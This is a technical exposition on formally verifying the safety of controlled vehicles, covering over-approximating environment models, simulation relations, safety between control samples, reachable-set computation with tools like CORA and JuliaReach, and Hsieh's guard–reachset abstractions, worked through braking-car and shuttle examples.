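Leaving out a variable can ruin a safety proof even when the requirement doesn't mention that variable. For example, suppose a car approaches a barrier 100 metres ahead at no more than 30 metres per second. In each step of 0.1 seconds, it either cruises at constant speed or brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The controller reads the gap to the barrier, and the speed is latent. At top speed the car needs 30²/12 = 75 metres to stop, so a controller that brakes at once is safe.

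A simpler model leaves out the speed. In one step, a braking car covers at most 30 × 0.1 − ½ × 6 × 0.1² = 2.97 metres and a cruising car at most 3 metres, so the model lets the gap shrink by anything from 0 to the maximum for that action. This treats the speed as an unknown disturbance with known bounds, as Meyer and Dimarogonas do with the state variables that one of their partial models leaves out.

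This model is a valid over-approximation, provided that the proof can exclude states that no run reaches. The third condition applies to every state of the plant, including one in which the car travels at 40 metres per second and covers 4 metres in a step. No run reaches that state, because the car starts at no more than 30 metres per second and never speeds up. Lynch and Vaandrager show that a simulation proof can use such facts. Once the prover has established an invariant of the plant, the proof has to match only steps between states that satisfy it.

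The model is valid, but it is not enough to prove that the car stops in time. It allows a braking car to cover 2.97 metres in every step, so the car can go through the barrier on the 34th step. This run is spurious because, after one step of braking, the car has slowed to 29.4 metres per second and can cover at most 2.91 metres in the next step.

No invariant can make the proof work. An invariant that contains a state with some gap must also contain one where the gap is 2.97 metres smaller, since the model allows that step under either command. Repeating the step eventually brings the car to the barrier, so the only safe set closed under the model's steps is the empty set, which contains no starting state. Tighter bounds would not help, because for every distance up to 2.97 metres there is a speed at which a braking car covers exactly that distance. The model no longer tracks, from one step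 to the next, that braking has slowed the car.

A model that restores the speed v can be crude in other respects. Let g be the gap, let v always lie between 0 and 30, and allow any step that satisfies the following conditions:

- when braking, g′ − v′²/12 ≥ g − v²/12
- when cruising, g′ ≥ g − 3

Since v²/12 is the braking distance, the first condition requires only that the car's stopping point does not move forwards. This holds for the plant and would also hold for a car with stronger brakes. Suppose the controller brakes whenever the gap is 78 metres or less. As with the train earlier, the invariant is that the gap is greater than the braking distance, g > v²/12. Braking preserves the invariant by the first condition. The car cruises only when the gap is above 78 metres, so more than 75 metres remain afterwards, which is enough to stop from any speed the car can have.

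The controller never observes the speed and assumes the worst case. The model also allows a car moving at 30 metres per second to be 75 metres further on and stationary a tenth of a second later. The proof still holds with this model, but was impossible with the model that had no speed, even though that model seems more sensible.

### Stricter and looser comparisons

For safety, it is enough that the model allows every sequence of percepts and commands that the plant can produce. This condition, called inclusion of behaviours, follows from a simulation relation, but it can also hold without one when the model is nondeterministic.

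Suppose that in the detailed environment a car approaches a junction in one step and brakes in the next, stopping after either 10 or 20 metres, and that the distance is not determined until it brakes. A simple environment might have the same two behaviours but fix the road's grip as good or poor in the first step and store it in a latent variable. A simulation relation would then have to relate the detailed state after the first step to a simple state with either good or poor grip. No such relation exists, because the state with good grip cannot match a stop after 20 metres and the state with poor grip cannot match a stop after 10. Leaving the grip open until the car brakes would remove the problem, so simple environments should fix latent variables as late as possible.

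Lynch and Vaandrager also describe backward simulations, which match each step starting from its end. They prove that forward and backward simulations, combined through an intermediate system, can establish any inclusion of finite behaviours. Forward simulation alone is enough when the model is deterministic, meaning here that its observed behaviour determines its state, as in a model with no latent variables and a single starting state.

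The stricter notion is preferable because it is easier to check. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, note that checking whether a given relation is a simulation takes polynomial time for finite systems. Checking inclusion is much harder for finite systems and infeasible for most infinite ones.

Bisimulation is stricter still, because it requires a single relation under which each system can match every step of the other. Two systems that simulate each other through separate relations may not be bisimilar. A bisimilar model has no spurious counterexamples, because exactly the same percepts are reachable in it as in the plant. For the same reason, it cannot allow anything that the plant never does, and a model like the shuttle's is so simple because it can.

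Other variants allow some error. Girard and Pappas define an approximate simulation, in which the observations of related states may differ by at most δ, and every step of the plant must have a matching step in the model that keeps the observations within δ. The plant is then safe if everything the model can reach is more than δ away from the unsafe states. When two such simulations are chained, their errors add up. Control engineers use both one-way and two-way versions, which are defined in *Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2015). *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) studies when a nonlinear control system has an approximately equivalent model with only countably many states.

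It matters who chooses the matching step. Mallik, Schmuck and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems*, object that ordinary approximate bisimulation lets the designer pick a convenient disturbance for the second system, even though that disturbance may come from a neighbouring machine. They replace it with a relation that must hold for every pair of sufficiently close disturbances. Hsieh's third condition also lets the prover pick the matching step, but this is harmless because the safety proof covers every step the model allows.

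An error in the percepts would invalidate the transfer proof as it stands, because the controller has to make the same move in both runs. The shuttle turns round at exactly 100, so if the plant were at 99.9 when the model was at 100, the two controllers would issue opposite commands. Adding the error to the model fixes this. The approximate position becomes a latent variable, and the percept may be any value within δ of it. The simulation is then exact again, but the model has an extra variable and the safety proof has to hold for every percept in that range.

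## A continuous-time plant as an environment

The transfer proof works for any set of steps, but engineers usually describe a vehicle with differential equations, which have no steps. Hsieh makes such equations one component of the turn-taking system by dividing the motion into steps at the moments when the controller acts.

### From a differential equation to a step

Let x be the plant's full physical state, for instance a car's position, speed and heading, and let c be the command. The state equation

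dx/dt = f(x, c)

gives the rate at which the state changes. The controller can change the command only on its own turn, so c stays constant in between, for at most the control period ΔT. Control engineers call this a zero-order hold. We write ξ(x, c, t) (xi) for the state that the plant reaches after time t if it starts at x and the command stays at c.

This notation makes sense only if there is exactly one such state. Hsieh therefore requires f to be locally Lipschitz in x, which means that around every state there is a constant L such that

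|f(x, c) − f(y, c)| ≤ L |x − y|

for all nearby x and y. The equation dx/dt = 2√|x| shows what can happen otherwise. The square root is infinitely steep at 0, so no L is large enough, and an object at 0 can either stay there forever or move off along x = t². Jumps in the command between periods do no harm, because each period's motion starts where the last one ended. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) notes that solutions remain unique as long as the controller is piecewise continuous.

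The Lipschitz condition guarantees a solution for some time, but not necessarily for a whole control period. The equation dx/dt = x² satisfies the condition, yet from x = 1 the solution is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one second. Hsieh's definition assumes that the solution exists for the whole period, so engineers have to check this separately, for example by showing that the state stays in a bounded region.

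The function f does not depend on time, so the same state and command always produce the same motion. Because of this time invariance, one relation can be used for every period. If a car's brakes weaken as they heat up, their temperature has to be part of x.

The controller sees only the percept p = out(x), where out is the output function. The plant's latent variables are x and a clock, and it can go from (x, *clk*, p) to (x′, *clk*′, p′) under the command c if:

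- 0 ≤ *clk*′ − *clk* ≤ ΔT
- x′ = ξ(x, c, *clk*′ − *clk*)
- p = out(x) and p′ = out(x′)

If a shuttle has no inertia and its speed is always κ times its distance to the target, solving d*pos*/dt = κ(*tgt* − *pos*) shows that over any time t it covers a fraction 1 − e^(−κt) of the distance that remained at the start. This fraction is always between 0 and 1, so the shuttle model's limit on overshoot holds for any gain and any period. The projection test still fails, because Hsieh's general definition allows steps of zero length while the shuttle model requires the clock to advance. Changing either inequality fixes this, and safety is unaffected because a step of zero length changes nothing.

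### Why a solver cannot use this relation

The inertia-free shuttle is unusual in having a formula for ξ, and even that formula contains an exponential, which many SMT solvers cannot handle. An ordinary manoeuvre may have no such formula. For example, a car moving at constant speed while the driver turns the wheel steadily roughly follows a clothoid, a curve whose curvature grows at a constant rate along its length. The coordinates of a clothoid are integrals that cannot be expressed in elementary functions.

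The output function can be an obstacle even when the motion is simple. For a car that steers by camera, out(x) includes how the road looks from x in the current light and what a neural network computes from the image, and nobody can write that as a formula of manageable size.

The simulation conditions still apply to such a relation, but an SMT solver can no longer check them. A simulator can't check them either, since each run gives one approximate path from one starting state, and the proof has to cover infinitely many. The usual substitute is a reachability tool, which bounds all the paths from a set of states at once.

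### Safety between samples

The condition on the clock also lets a proof cover the vehicle's motion between samples. A step may last any time up to ΔT, so every point that the plant passes through during a period is the end of some step. If no step leaves the invariant, the whole path stays inside it. If the condition were *clk*′ − *clk* = ΔT, the relation would contain only the end of each period, and a proof would not cover the path between samples.

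Platzer's lecture slides *Reactions & Delays* give the example of a bouncing ball that must not rise above height 5. Gravity is 1. Once a second, a controller predicts the ball's height one second ahead, which is x + v − ½ for height x and upward speed v, and knocks the ball down with a paddle if the prediction exceeds 5. If the ball is at 4.95 and rising at 0.5, the controller leaves it alone because it will be at 4.95 again a second later, but halfway through that second the ball is at 5.075, above the limit.

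This controller would pass verification under a relation for exactly one second, because any ball it leaves alone is at 5 or below when the second ends. A relation for up to one second includes the step from 4.95 to 5.075, so the proof correctly fails. Platzer repairs the controller by adding a test that uses the ball's energy.

How much this matters depends mostly on the control period. If the magnitude of the acceleration never exceeds a and the position is within a limit at both ends of a period T, the path can exceed the limit by at most aT²/8 in between. For the ball, that is 0.125. For a car that accelerates or brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared, it is 75 centimetres with a period of one second, but only 0.75 centimetres with a period of 0.1 seconds. Engineers could simply tighten the limit by that much.

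Checking for collisions only at sample times can miss obstacles that a vehicle passes through between samples. At 30 metres per second and ten samples a second, the vehicle moves 3 metres between samples, so a car could drive through a parked motorcycle with both sampled positions clear of it.

Hsieh's relation covers the whole period, so the environment's turn can end at any moment in it, and the controller then acts on what it reads. If the real controller runs on a fixed schedule, the proof also has to cover decisions the controller never makes, and it may fail because of them. For such a controller, one can instead prove separately that the path is safe throughout the period and that the state at the end of the period is in the invariant. Hsieh's relation is more demanding, but it also covers a controller that sometimes runs early.

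### How other methods treat the gap

Some methods give guarantees only at the sample times. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) defines a "practical safety" that concerns only these times. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) divides the state space into boxes and connects two boxes if some motion leads from one to the other in exactly one period. Its guarantee also holds at the sample times. For the time in between, the paper assumes in a footnote that the periods and boxes leave no "holes" between the boxes that a path visits.

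A safety margin can make that assumption checkable. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (Li, Liu and Ozay, 2015) counts a box as safe only if every state within a distance δ of its centre is safe. Its theorem requires every path that starts in the box to stay within δ of the centre for the whole period. Together, these conditions keep every path from a safe box safe throughout the period, but δ has to be at least the distance travelled in that time. The car at 30 metres per second would need a margin of at least 3 metres in its direction of travel.

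In *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems*, Pruekprasert and Eberhart (2025) record more about each period, namely whether a property holds throughout, only at the start, only at the end, or never. A path that is safe at both ends of a period but unsafe in the middle fits none of these categories, so they assume that no path crosses the same boundary twice within a period. The ball at 4.95 violates this assumption. They explain that allowing such paths would require extra categories, and that the category of a compound property would then no longer follow from those of its parts. They suggest proving the assumption with a function that changes in only one direction after a crossing, which leaves the hard part of the problem to a separate proof.

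A controller can also account for the gap between updates when it chooses commands. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, simulated a robot that starts 3 units from the centre of a round obstacle of radius 1 and updates its command every 0.1 seconds. A standard method, which is correct if the command can change continuously, let the robot cross the obstacle's edge when it initially headed straight for the obstacle or 15 degrees to one side.

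Their own method uses a function of the state that must not become negative, and a bound M on the size of its second derivative. During a period, the function then stays above a parabola that opens downwards. Such a parabola is non-negative throughout the period if it is non-negative at both ends, so the method picks a command that meets this condition. In the simulation, this requirement was so strict that the robot ran out of permissible commands from starting headings of 0, 15, 30 and 90 degrees. A relaxed version, in which the function may fall as far as zero by the end of the period, succeeded from all of them. The theorem needs a true bound M, but the simulations estimated it from five points in each period.

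*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead limits how much the safety function may change from one sample to the next, and adds a margin for the path between samples. *An Adaptive-Sampling Control Framework for Constrained Linear Systems with Robust Safety Guarantees* (2026) varies how long each command lasts, since a long hold may be harmless in open space but unsafe near a boundary. In Hsieh's framework, the length of the hold could become part of the command.

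### A shuttle with inertia

So far the shuttle model has faced only vehicles that can change speed instantly. A vehicle with inertia behaves more like a weight on a damped spring, with the spring attached to the target:

- d*pos*/dt = *vel*
- d*vel*/dt = ω²(*tgt* − *pos*) − 2ζω *vel*

Here ω (omega) sets how fast the vehicle responds, and ζ (zeta) is the damping ratio. If ζ is between 0 and 1, a vehicle that starts from rest overshoots its target by a fraction exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) of the trip. A damping ratio of about 0.69 gives 5%, the overshoot that the model allows. With ω = 0.2 per second, the vehicle starts with an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared and reaches a top speed of just over 9 metres per second, which is plausible for a car. If the target stays at 100, the trip to work goes as follows.

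| Time (s) | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16.1 | 100 | 2.16 |
| 21.7 | 105 | 0 |
| 37.8 | 100 | −0.11 |
| 43.4 | 99.75 | 0 |

Despite the matching 5%, the vehicle fails the projection test. The 5% describes a whole trip that starts from rest, while the model applies it to every single step, whatever the vehicle's speed. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, this one trip breaks the model's rules in several ways:

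- At 16.1 seconds the vehicle is at its target, where the model says it must stay, but it is moving at 2.16 metres per second and rolls on.
- For the next 5.6 seconds it moves away from its target. The fraction covered is negative in more than fifty consecutive steps, and the model allows none of them.
- Just before it arrives, a step from 99.9 takes it to about 100.1. That is more than twice the distance that remained, and the model allows 1.05 times.

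The third simulation condition fails because the model cannot match every step of the plant. The transfer theorem's other premises still hold: the percepts agree, both environments start at home, and the controller is still safe with the model. But without the third condition, the controller's safety with the model does not imply that it is safe with this vehicle.

The rule that a vehicle stays at its target never applies under Hsieh's controller, because the controller switches to the other stop as soon as the vehicle arrives. But switching on position alone breaks the model's rule that a vehicle never moves away from its target. The vehicle is still moving outwards when its target becomes 0, so it briefly moves away from the target, reaching 100.53 before it stops.

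The vehicle now starts its trip home from 100.53 instead of 100. Unless the controller reads exactly 0 as the vehicle passes home, the vehicle overshoots by 5% of 100.53 and reaches −5.03. The stronger invariant implied that the shuttle stays between −5 and 105. That theorem holds for the model but not for the vehicle, which passes the lower bound by about 3 centimetres. The vehicle does stay within the wider fence from −6 to 106, but the proof based on the model no longer shows this.

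An exact reading of 100 is unlikely in practice. Platzer (2013) remarks in *Lecture Notes on Events & Delays* that building a controller that reacts at one exact height is nearly impossible. A practical controller would accept a range of positions around 100. If it still ignored speed, it would turn a moving vehicle round on every trip.

The same notes warn against the kind of mistake found in the shuttle model. In one version of the bouncing ball, the equations of motion apply only up to height 5, so the ball is provably safe because the model contains no motion above that height. The rule that a vehicle stays at its target similarly treats as physics something that only good control could achieve.

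### Adding speed or waiting for rest

Allowing more overshoot does not fix the model. When the vehicle is a millimetre from its target and still moving, it can travel hundreds of times the remaining distance in one step, either toward the target or away from it, so no reasonable ρ is large enough.

One fix is to add speed to the model as a latent variable. The vehicle then has to stay at its target only if its speed is zero. Otherwise, a bound on its energy can limit how far it rolls. As with the braking car, the invariant must also include speed, but the controller does not need to measure it.

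The other repair changes the controller so that the vehicle turns round only when it is close to its stop and nearly at rest. The controller must either receive speed as a percept or estimate it from successive positions. Suppose it waits until the vehicle is within half a metre of the stop and slower than 0.1 metres per second. The shuttle first meets both conditions after about 38 seconds, so it turns round then instead of at 16 seconds. The next trip starts at most about 100.5 metres from its target, so the overshoot is at most about 5.03 metres and the fence from −6 to 106 is wide enough.

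Waiting fixes the model only if the environment's turn lasts for the whole trip and ends when the vehicle is nearly at rest, because the vehicle still moves away from its target in the middle of each trip. When the vehicle starts from rest, the fraction of the distance covered stays between 0 and 1.05, so the old rule holds along the entire path, with a small allowance for any remaining speed. But the controller then cannot issue any command for 38 seconds, including an emergency stop, so a shuttle that shares its road with others needs the model that includes speed.

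## Building an abstraction from reachable sets

The shuttle model failed because its clauses were chosen to make the safety proof work, and a vehicle with inertia does not satisfy them. Engineers can instead compute the set of states the plant can reach during one control period and use that set as the environment model. This model covers the plant by construction, so they only have to check that it is tight enough to prove safety.

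### All the paths from a set of states

Let X₀ be a set of plant states and U₀ a set of commands. The reachable set over one control period is

Reach(X₀, U₀) = {ξ(x, c, t) : x in X₀, c in U₀, 0 ≤ t ≤ ΔT}.

It contains every state that the plant passes through during the period, including the starting states themselves.

Take the inertia-free shuttle with a gain of 1, so that d*pos*/dt = *tgt* − *pos*. Suppose it starts somewhere between 0 and 1, its target is somewhere between 99 and 101, and the control period is 0.1 seconds. The solution is

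*pos*(t) = e^(−t) *pos*(0) + (1 − e^(−t)) *tgt*.

Neither coefficient is negative, so the vehicle gets furthest at the end of the period, given the largest starting position and the largest target. That position is 101 − 100e^(−0.1), or about 10.516. The vehicle only moves forwards, so its lowest position is 0, at the start. The position therefore stays within [0, 10.52].

Most plants have no such formula, and Hsieh notes that computing reachable sets exactly is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can do it for every plant. Reachability tools compute an over-approximation instead, because a set that is too small could leave out an unsafe path.

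### Computing a bound without solving the equation

A tool that has only the differential equation faces a circular problem, because the shuttle's position and velocity depend on each other. One way to solve it is to guess a range for the position and check that the shuttle stays within it. If the position stays between 0 and 12, the velocity is between 87 and 101. In a tenth of a second the shuttle then moves at most 10.1, so from a starting position of at most 1 it gets no further than 11.1, which is within the guessed range.

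*Analysis of Real-Time Control Systems using First-Order Continuization* (Gaukler, 2020) shows that this argument proves nothing if the simplified model confines the vehicle to the guessed range. The computed positions then cannot leave that range, so the check confirms any guess, including the false one that the shuttle stays between 0 and 2.

In the correct version, the simplified model must be free to leave the guessed range, and its velocity bounds must also hold in a small buffer zone around that range. The real vehicle moves continuously, so it cannot leave the range without passing through the buffer. The simplified model still covers its motion there, so the computed positions would include any escape. With a buffer of 0.1 on each side, the shuttle's velocity is between 86.9 and 101.1 and its highest position is 11.11, still below 12. If the check fails, Gaukler suggests enlarging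 the computed range and using it as the next guess.

For longer times, tools divide the period into short steps of length δ. This is the tool's own step, and the controller plays no part in it. Doyen and colleagues describe the procedure for affine plants, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where u is an unknown input from a bounded set:

1. Choose a shape for the sets, such as boxes.
2. Cover the first step. Compute where the starting set lands after time δ, and take the smallest convex set that contains both. Then enlarge it, because the paths in between are curved. Call the result Ω₀.
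3. Move the whole set forward by δ. Multiplying by the matrix e^(Aδ) accounts for the plant's own motion, and adding a set Ψ accounts for everything that the input could contribute. This gives Ωₖ₊₁ = e^(Aδ)Ωₖ ⊕ Ψ, where ⊕ adds every member of one set to every member of the other.
4. Repeat until the steps cover the period. The sets Ω₀, Ω₁, … together contain the reachable set.

The shape matters because the tool has to store and transform it at every step.

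| Shape | What the tool stores | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Box | lowest and highest value of each variable | loses every connection between variables |
| Ellipsoid | a centre and a matrix | the sum of two ellipsoids is not an ellipsoid |
| Zonotope | a centre and a list of vectors, each added with a factor between −1 and 1 | the list grows with each sum, and intersections are not zonotopes |
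| Polyhedron | linear inequalities or corner points | the number of either can explode |
| Support function | how far the set extends in each direction | intersection and containment are hard to compute |

Nonlinear plants, including any car that can turn, need an extra step. The tool can replace the equations with an affine approximation around a chosen point and treat the approximation error as another unknown input. It has to bound this error over a whole region, so a larger region gives a larger bound. Alternatively, it can use Taylor models, which represent the states as a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

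### How the error builds up

Each step starts from the over-approximation that the last one produced, so errors compound. In the shuttle example, the vehicles furthest behind move fastest and catch up with the others, but the guessing method adds the highest velocity, which belongs to the lowest position, to the highest position. Even with extremely short steps, the range it computes for time t has a width of about 3e^t − 2. This is 1.3 at the end of the control period, when the true width is 1.1, and 443 after five seconds, when the true width is 2. The affine procedure avoids this error because its matrix moves each position with its own velocity.

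The shape can cause exponential growth too. If a plant rotates its states by 45 degrees in each step and a tool encloses them in boxes, a square of states needs a box 1.41 times as wide after one step. The tool then rotates that box and encloses it in a larger one. After a full turn, the box is 16 times as wide as the square, although every state is back where it started. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. Doyen and colleagues explain that, for affine plants, a tool can avoid it by applying the whole accumulated rotation to the original square and drawing a box around the result only once. The box is then never more than 1.41 times too wide.

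Their bound on the total error for affine plants is roughly proportional to the step δ, but it grows exponentially with the length of time covered. This growth favours Hsieh's approach, where the tool only has to cover one control period because the inductive invariant extends the proof to unlimited time.

### What the tools could handle in 2026

Developers of reachability tools run a yearly friendly competition on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of two tools, CORA and JuliaReach, on linear plants. The largest problem either tool solved has 125,000 variables and models heat spreading through a block. CORA solved it in 20 minutes, but neither tool solved the version with a million variables.

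Reachable sets can take far longer to compute when unknown inputs vary within the period than when they stay constant. For a vibrating beam with 2,000 variables, JuliaReach needed 3.7 seconds when the load was unknown but constant and 869 seconds when it could vary. CORA needed 37 and 68 seconds. In Hsieh's framework, the controller holds commands constant within each period, but gusts of wind can vary. JuliaReach solved the varying case in 6.5 seconds when it treated time as discrete, but that result does not cover what happens between sample times.

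Nonlinear plants are much harder. In a companion report with the same title, Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) compare six tools. Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex and JuliaReach propagate sets, while PRoTECT searches for barrier certificates and KeYmaera X can produce machine-checked proofs. In one problem, a car follows a planned path through traffic. The system has ten variables, including those for the planned path, and bounded errors affect both the car's measurements and its motion. Three tools verified that the car avoids collisions. JuliaReach took 32 seconds, CORA 152 and DynIbex 573. JuliaReach cannot handle disturbances that vary over time and treated them as unknown constants, so its result is weaker.

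The size of the starting set can matter as much as the number of variables. On a model of enzyme activity with seven variables, CORA's running time rose from 9 seconds to 248 when the starting box became ten times as wide. DynIbex went from 12 seconds to 30 minutes, even though its developers cut the larger box into 64 pieces. JuliaReach took about a second for either box. On a pair of coupled oscillators, CORA had to split the starting set into 13 parts to keep the error from growing out of control. A user who gets a useless answer from one tool has good reason to try another.

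*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to predict a vehicle's next reachable set, so that a car could run the calculation while driving. The network is faster than the set operations it replaces. But a predicted set is not guaranteed to contain the true one, and the method checks safety only at discrete times, so its output cannot replace an over-approximation in the argument that follows.

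### Turning a reachable set into a rule

Hsieh's guard–reachset assumption turns the output of a reachability tool into a formula. It consists of two conditions. The guard G concerns the latent variables, percepts and command before a step. The condition RS concerns only the latent variables and percepts after it. For a starting set X₀ and a set of commands U₀, they must satisfy two requirements:

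- If G holds, the plant's state is in X₀ and the command is in U₀.
- If the plant's new state is in Reach(X₀, U₀), then RS holds for that state and the percept it produces.

The environment model is then the rule "G implies RS". In the shuttle example, the rule is that if *pos* is in [0, 1] and *tgt* is in [99, 101], then *pos*′ is in [0, 10.52].

To prove that the rule over-approximates the plant, take any plant step from state x to state x′ under command c. If G holds before the step, x is in X₀ and c is in U₀. The step lasts some time t between 0 and ΔT, and x′ = ξ(x, c, t), so x′ is in the reachable set and RS holds. If G does not hold, the implication is true whatever x′ is. The rule therefore allows every plant step, as the projection test requires. The test's other check, on starting states, is trivial if the model and the plant have the same starting states.

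The proof uses only the fact that RS contains the reachable set, so it holds however loose the tool's over-approximation is. It also holds for any output function, although the second requirement can then be hard to meet. That requirement is immediate for a position sensor, but a camera also requires a bound on what the perception software outputs from every state in the set.

If the guard for a shuttle with inertia mentions only position and target, speed is a hidden variable, and X₀ has to include every speed the shuttle could have at that position to meet the first requirement. As with the braking car, a model that ignores speed may then be too loose to prove anything.

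### Generating rules and checking them

A single rule is far too weak for a safety proof. Outside its guard the model permits anything, so under the rule above a shuttle at 50 may jump to 1,000. Engineers therefore compute many reachable sets and require all the rules at once:

(G₁ ⇒ RS₁) ∧ (G₂ ⇒ RS₂) ∧ … ∧ (Gₙ ⇒ RSₙ).

The rules all pass the projection test, so their conjunction does too. Together, the guards must cover every combination of state and command that the invariant and the auxiliary predicate allow. If they miss a combination, the model lets the vehicle jump out of the invariant from there, and the environment step fails. The number of guards needed can grow quickly with the number of variables.

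Hsieh calls the procedure "generate-then-verify". Engineers choose guards, a tool computes the reachable sets, and a solver checks whether the resulting model preserves the invariant. If it does, the model is a safe abstraction.

In this example, the same shuttle has the fence from −6 to 106 as its invariant and targets of 0 or 100. A first attempt might use one guard for the whole fence and both targets. The guessing method then combines the fastest outward velocity with the outermost position, which gives a possible range of about −17.8 to 117.8 for the shuttle's position. The check fails, although this shuttle never leaves the fence.

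Splitting the guard solves the problem. For the target 100, three pieces are enough.

| Starting position | Bounds on velocity | Computed positions |
|---|---|---|
| −6 to 80 | 8.9 to 106.1 | −6 to 90.61 |
| 80 to 101 | −3.3 to 20.5 | 79.67 to 103.05 |
| 101 to 106 | −6.1 to −0.2 | 100.39 to 106 |

The velocity bounds include a buffer of 0.1 around each guessed range. In the first piece, every velocity is positive, so the vehicle cannot fall below −6, and in the last piece, every velocity is negative, so it cannot rise above 106. All the computed positions are inside the fence. Three mirror-image rules cover the target 0, and the six rules together are a safe abstraction.

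Splitting helps whenever the tool's error comes from grouping states that should be kept separate. A smaller step size δ helps when the error comes from the tool's own steps, and software can search for a suitable δ automatically. On randomly generated problems in the 2026 competition, JuliaReach started with a step of 0.01, halved it after every inconclusive result, and stopped once it fell below 0.00001.

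Shortening the control period also shrinks the reachable set, since every state the plant can reach in 0.05 seconds is among those it can reach in 0.1, but the real controller then has to run at the faster rate. In the shuttle example, a shorter period would not have replaced the splitting, because with a single guard and a period of 0.01 seconds, the guessing method still predicts positions up to about 107.1.

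The last piece in the table only just passes, because its highest computed position is exactly 106, the edge of the invariant. A tool that enlarges its sets evenly in all directions would compute a maximum slightly above 106, and the check would fail however small the pieces were. If the controller runs on a fixed schedule, engineers can use the alternative check described earlier, which requires the whole path to be safe but only the end of the period to be inside the invariant. A shuttle that starts at 106 with target 100 is back at 105.43 after 0.1 seconds, which leaves room for the tool's error. The alternative check also requires the safe region to extend slightly beyond the invariant.

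None of this helps if the plant itself leaves the invariant. Suppose the shuttle has inertia but the invariant restricts only its position. The invariant then includes a shuttle at 105.9 metres moving outwards at 9 metres per second, which crosses the fence in about a hundredth of a second. As with the braking car, the invariant must also restrict speed. If some run reaches 105.9 metres at that speed, the engineers have to change the controller or the shuttle.

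### A racecar and a drone

Hsieh tried the method on two simulated vehicles, a tenth-scale racecar and a quadrotor drone. Each started in a small rectangle around (−3, −3) and travelled to a target at (3, −1). The fence was a rectangle with corners at (−4, −4) and (4, 0). The tool DryVR computed the reachable sets from simulated runs of the whole trip, so the sets come with a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

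The car's reachable set stayed inside the fence, and Hsieh concluded that the resulting rule was a safe abstraction. The drone's set was larger and crossed the fence, so Hsieh found no safe abstraction for it. The crossing could be spurious, but Hsieh attributed it to severe overshoot and said the drone may temporarily leave the fence.

The published plot shows the method succeeding with the car for one starting region and one target. Hsieh points out that a complete abstraction needs guards for every starting position in the fence and every target that the auxiliary predicate allows. Some of the other starting regions would touch the fence, where any enlargement of the computed set makes the check fail.

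The example also sets the maximum overshoot to a third, which does not fit the layout. Under the condition Hsieh gave for the shuttle, a fence from −4 to 4 would then require targets between −2 and 2 in that direction, but this target is at 3. The result for the car does not depend on the chosen maximum, because the computed set reflects the simulated car's overshoot.

In another application, where several robots arrange themselves in a line, Hsieh tested the assumption that a quadrotor stays inside a fence if its position and target are both inside. With a simple flight controller, the same drone model overshot and its reachable set left the fence. After Hsieh retuned the controller to settle faster, the set stayed inside. This test too used one starting region and one target region. The assumption also covers targets on the fence line, where any overshoot would violate it. Retuning changes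 the plant, so reachable sets computed for the old version no longer apply.

### Reusing one computation

Many vehicles move in the same way wherever they are, which saves a great deal of computation. Let γ (gamma) be a transformation of states and commands, such as a shift of both the vehicle and its target by the same amount. It is a symmetry of the plant if transforming the start and the command transforms the whole path:

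ξ(γx, γc, t) = γξ(x, c, t).

Applying this equation to every path gives Reach(γX₀, γU₀) = γReach(X₀, U₀), so the tool can transform a set it has already computed instead of computing a new one.

The inertia-free shuttle's velocity depends only on *tgt* − *pos*, so shifting both by d leaves the velocity unchanged. The rule computed above therefore holds for every d, and a vehicle that starts in [d, d + 1] with a target in [99 + d, 101 + d] stays in [d, d + 10.52]. The mirror image of the rule covers the return trip, where a vehicle that starts in [99, 100] with a target in [−1, 1] stays in [89.48, 100].

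A family of shifted rules can also limit how far the vehicle moves from its previous position, which a single rule cannot do because the condition RS involves only values after the step. If we compute the reachable set from a single position with the target 100 units ahead and allow every shift, the rules together require that 0 ≤ *pos*′ − *pos* ≤ 9.52 whenever *tgt* − *pos* = 100. This constraint has a similar form to the handwritten limit on overshoot, but it is derived from the plant.

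Hsieh uses the symmetry of a quadrotor's motion under shifts, rotations and reflections in the horizontal plane. For a quadrotor that starts at rest and flies at a constant height, the start and target have four coordinates in total, but only the distance between them matters. For a car at rest, the direction of the target relative to the car's heading also matters. If the vehicle is already moving, the starting set has to include its velocity, and rotations have to turn the velocity too.

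The symmetry has to hold for everything in the plant. A steady wind from the north preserves symmetry under shifts but breaks it under most rotations, and a hill breaks it under most shifts as well. The fence does not move with the vehicle, so a solver still has to compare each transformed set with it. For shifted boxes, this takes only a few numerical comparisons. A rotated box is no longer aligned with the axes, and enclosing it in an axis-aligned box makes the set larger, so the new box may cross the fence even if the rotated one does not.

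## Invariants of the differential equations themselves

A reachability tool bounds the plant's motion by following it through time, and its errors grow as it does so. We can also prove that the plant stays inside a set without computing its path. A path can leave the set only by crossing its boundary, and the differential equations give the direction of motion at every boundary point. If the motion points inwards at all of them, no path ever leaves the set.

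The inertia-free shuttle with a gain of 1 is a simple case. Its velocity is *tgt* − *pos*, where the target *tgt* is 0 or 100. The velocity is −106 or −6 at the fence post at 106, and 6 or 106 at the post at −6. The shuttle moves inwards at both posts, so it never leaves the fence. The numerical method needed six rules to prove this.

### The derivative test and its edge cases

Suppose a set consists of the states where g(x) ≤ 0. Along the plant's motion, g changes at the rate

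dg/dt = ∂g/∂x₁ · f₁(x, c) + … + ∂g/∂xₙ · fₙ(x, c),

which mathematicians call the Lie derivative of g. The formula contains f but not the solution ξ. If g and f are polynomials, so is the Lie derivative, and an SMT solver can reason about it.

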